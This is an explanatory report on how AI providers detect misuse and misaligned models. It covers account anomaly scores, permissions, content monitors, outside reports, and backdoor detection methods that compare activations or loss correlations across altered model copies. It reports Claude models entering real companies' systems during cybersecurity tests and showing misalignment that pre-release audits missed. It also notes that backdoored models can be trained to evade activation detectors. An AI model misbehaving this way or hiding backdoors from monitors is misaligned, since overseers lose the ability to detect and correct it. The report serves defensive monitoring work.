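Providers can measure false alarms separately for each language and compare each account with others that use the same language. Doing the same for disability would require sensitive information that many people would rather not give. Providers can less intrusively record the explanation when a reviewer clears an account, so that the same harmless habit doesn't trigger another alarm. The exception should cover only that habit, since a thief might later take over the account.

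### Four other grounds for an alarm

An alarm doesn't have to depend on how unusual a session is.

| Ground | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit permissions | Someone to decide in advance what each account or agent may do | Harm done by permitted means |
| Judgment of content | Access to requests and answers, and a definition of harm | Harm that depends on facts outside the conversation |
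| Outside intelligence | Evidence from victims, investigators or other companies | Anything they haven't noticed or shared |
| Comparison of internal activity | Access to the model's inner workings, and examples of it working normally | Misuse that the model processes in the normal way |

Permissions avoid the problem of shifting behavior because they don't depend on past use. If an agent isn't allowed to reach the internet, the operator can block its first attempt, whether or not other agents connect. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company put most of its engineering effort into limiting access, through isolated environments and controls on outgoing connections, and that many of its most surprising security failures involved these limits. Permissions don't work if a configuration error leaves the connection open, as happened in the cybersecurity tests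 in which Claude models entered real companies' systems. They also need updating when people's jobs change, and an administrator tired of requests may grant too much access.

Judging content can catch a dangerous request from an account with steady habits. But it misses a task split among accounts with no detectable connection, and it can mistake talk of harm for harm. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on conversations in which an agent refused a harmful request without acting on it. With most of the models tested, even monitors instructed to judge the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48 percent of these conversations. A provider might still want to know who made the requests, but it shouldn't count these conversations as harm done by the agent.

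Reports from outsiders can reveal harmful use that looks normal to the provider. If a bank reports a scam and passes on the messages its customers received, the provider can search for the account that wrote them. The provider also learns why the session matters, which it can't learn from an anomaly score. But these reports usually arrive after someone has been harmed, and an attacker can change addresses and wording once the details circulate. Outsiders can also report misbehaving models, as Anthropic says the UK AI Security Institute did with Claude Mythos 5.

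#### Comparing a model's internal activity with trusted examples

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside a model, even when the answer seems normal. Researchers mostly test it on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers. Many detectors compare the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) with those for normal inputs. An attacker can defeat these detectors by training the model to keep its activations normal while it misbehaves.

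Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether:

1. They collect a trusted set of examples that the model processes normally.
2. They make many slightly altered copies of the model by changing its parameters, the numbers it learned in training.
3. For each copy, they measure the loss, or how poorly it predicts a given answer, on every trusted example and on the new input. For the new input, they use the answer that the original model gave.
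4. They check whether the losses rise and fall together.

The score is the average over the trusted examples *i* of

Corr(loss on example *i*, loss on the new input),

where the correlation is taken across the altered copies. If the new answer relies on the same internal machinery as the trusted ones, the same alterations should damage both, and the correlation will be high. A backdoor relies on separate machinery, so its correlation is low.

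In one test, a language model answered helpfully unless a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The method scored an AUC of 0.982, while four activation-based detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.76. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors, the method scored 1.000 and the best of the four scored 0.910.

Even a detector with an AUC of 0.982 can miss many anomalies when false alarms have to be rare. If normal and anomalous scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would catch only about 45 percent of the anomalies.

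*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) returns to activations but deals with a problem of drift. Ordinary additional training changes a model's activations everywhere, which can conceal the change that matters. The method trains a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts by minimizing

the average over prompts *x* of Σ ‖*h*ᵣ(*x*) − *h*ₛ(*x*)‖²,

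where *h*ᵣ and *h*ₛ are the activations of the reference and suspect models, and the sum covers all layers. The reference model learns the harmless changes but not the hidden behavior, because the training prompts never trigger it. A large remaining difference on a new prompt is therefore a warning. If some of the training prompts did trigger the behavior, the reference model could learn that too.

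These methods are much better suited to catching models that misbehave than people who misuse them, because a model may use exactly the same internal processes to write a scammer's message as an honest one. Backdoors that researchers plant may also be easier to isolate than bad habits that a model develops in training. Choosing a trusted set of examples is hard because the provider has to trust how the model produced each answer as well as the answer itself. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models showed in the cybersecurity incidents, so examples from those audits might have seemed trustworthy.

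### Deciding what to examine first

The more thorough checks take too many resources to run on everything. Keenan and colleagues' method needs many computations for each input, so they suggest first using a less demanding activation-based detector to select which inputs to check. Account baselines could similarly select sessions for content checks. An anomaly score would then determine how soon a session is reviewed, while permissions, content or outside evidence would determine what happens to the account.

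Canale's system shows how to keep a closer review from dismissing the most suspicious alerts. Alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 went straight to analysts, and the language model could close the others only when it was at least 90 percent confident that they were harmless. As a result, 80 percent of the detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model concluded. The model judged 25 other attacks in the main test and closed none of them, but it closed four in a repeat on new simulated data.

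Providers can also respond to weak evidence without banning anyone. Anthropic built an option to turn off its computer-use tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. According to *Clio* (2024), which describes the company's system for grouping conversations, Anthropic did not take automated action against accounts based on those groups alone, partly because some innocent users would fall into a suspicious group.

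If a provider reviews sessions only in order of how unusual they are, it will reach a scammer with ordinary habits last. Suppose it has enough compute for a language model to read 100,000 of its 10 million daily sessions closely. It could choose 80,000 by anomaly score and 20,000 at random from the rest. An ordinary-looking session would then have about a 0.2 percent chance of a close reading. If a scam used 1,000 such sessions in a day, the model would have about an 87 percent chance of reading at least one, though it could still fail to detect the scam. Someone who needs only one such session would almost certainly avoid a close reading, so the provider still has to run a content check that uses less compute on every request.
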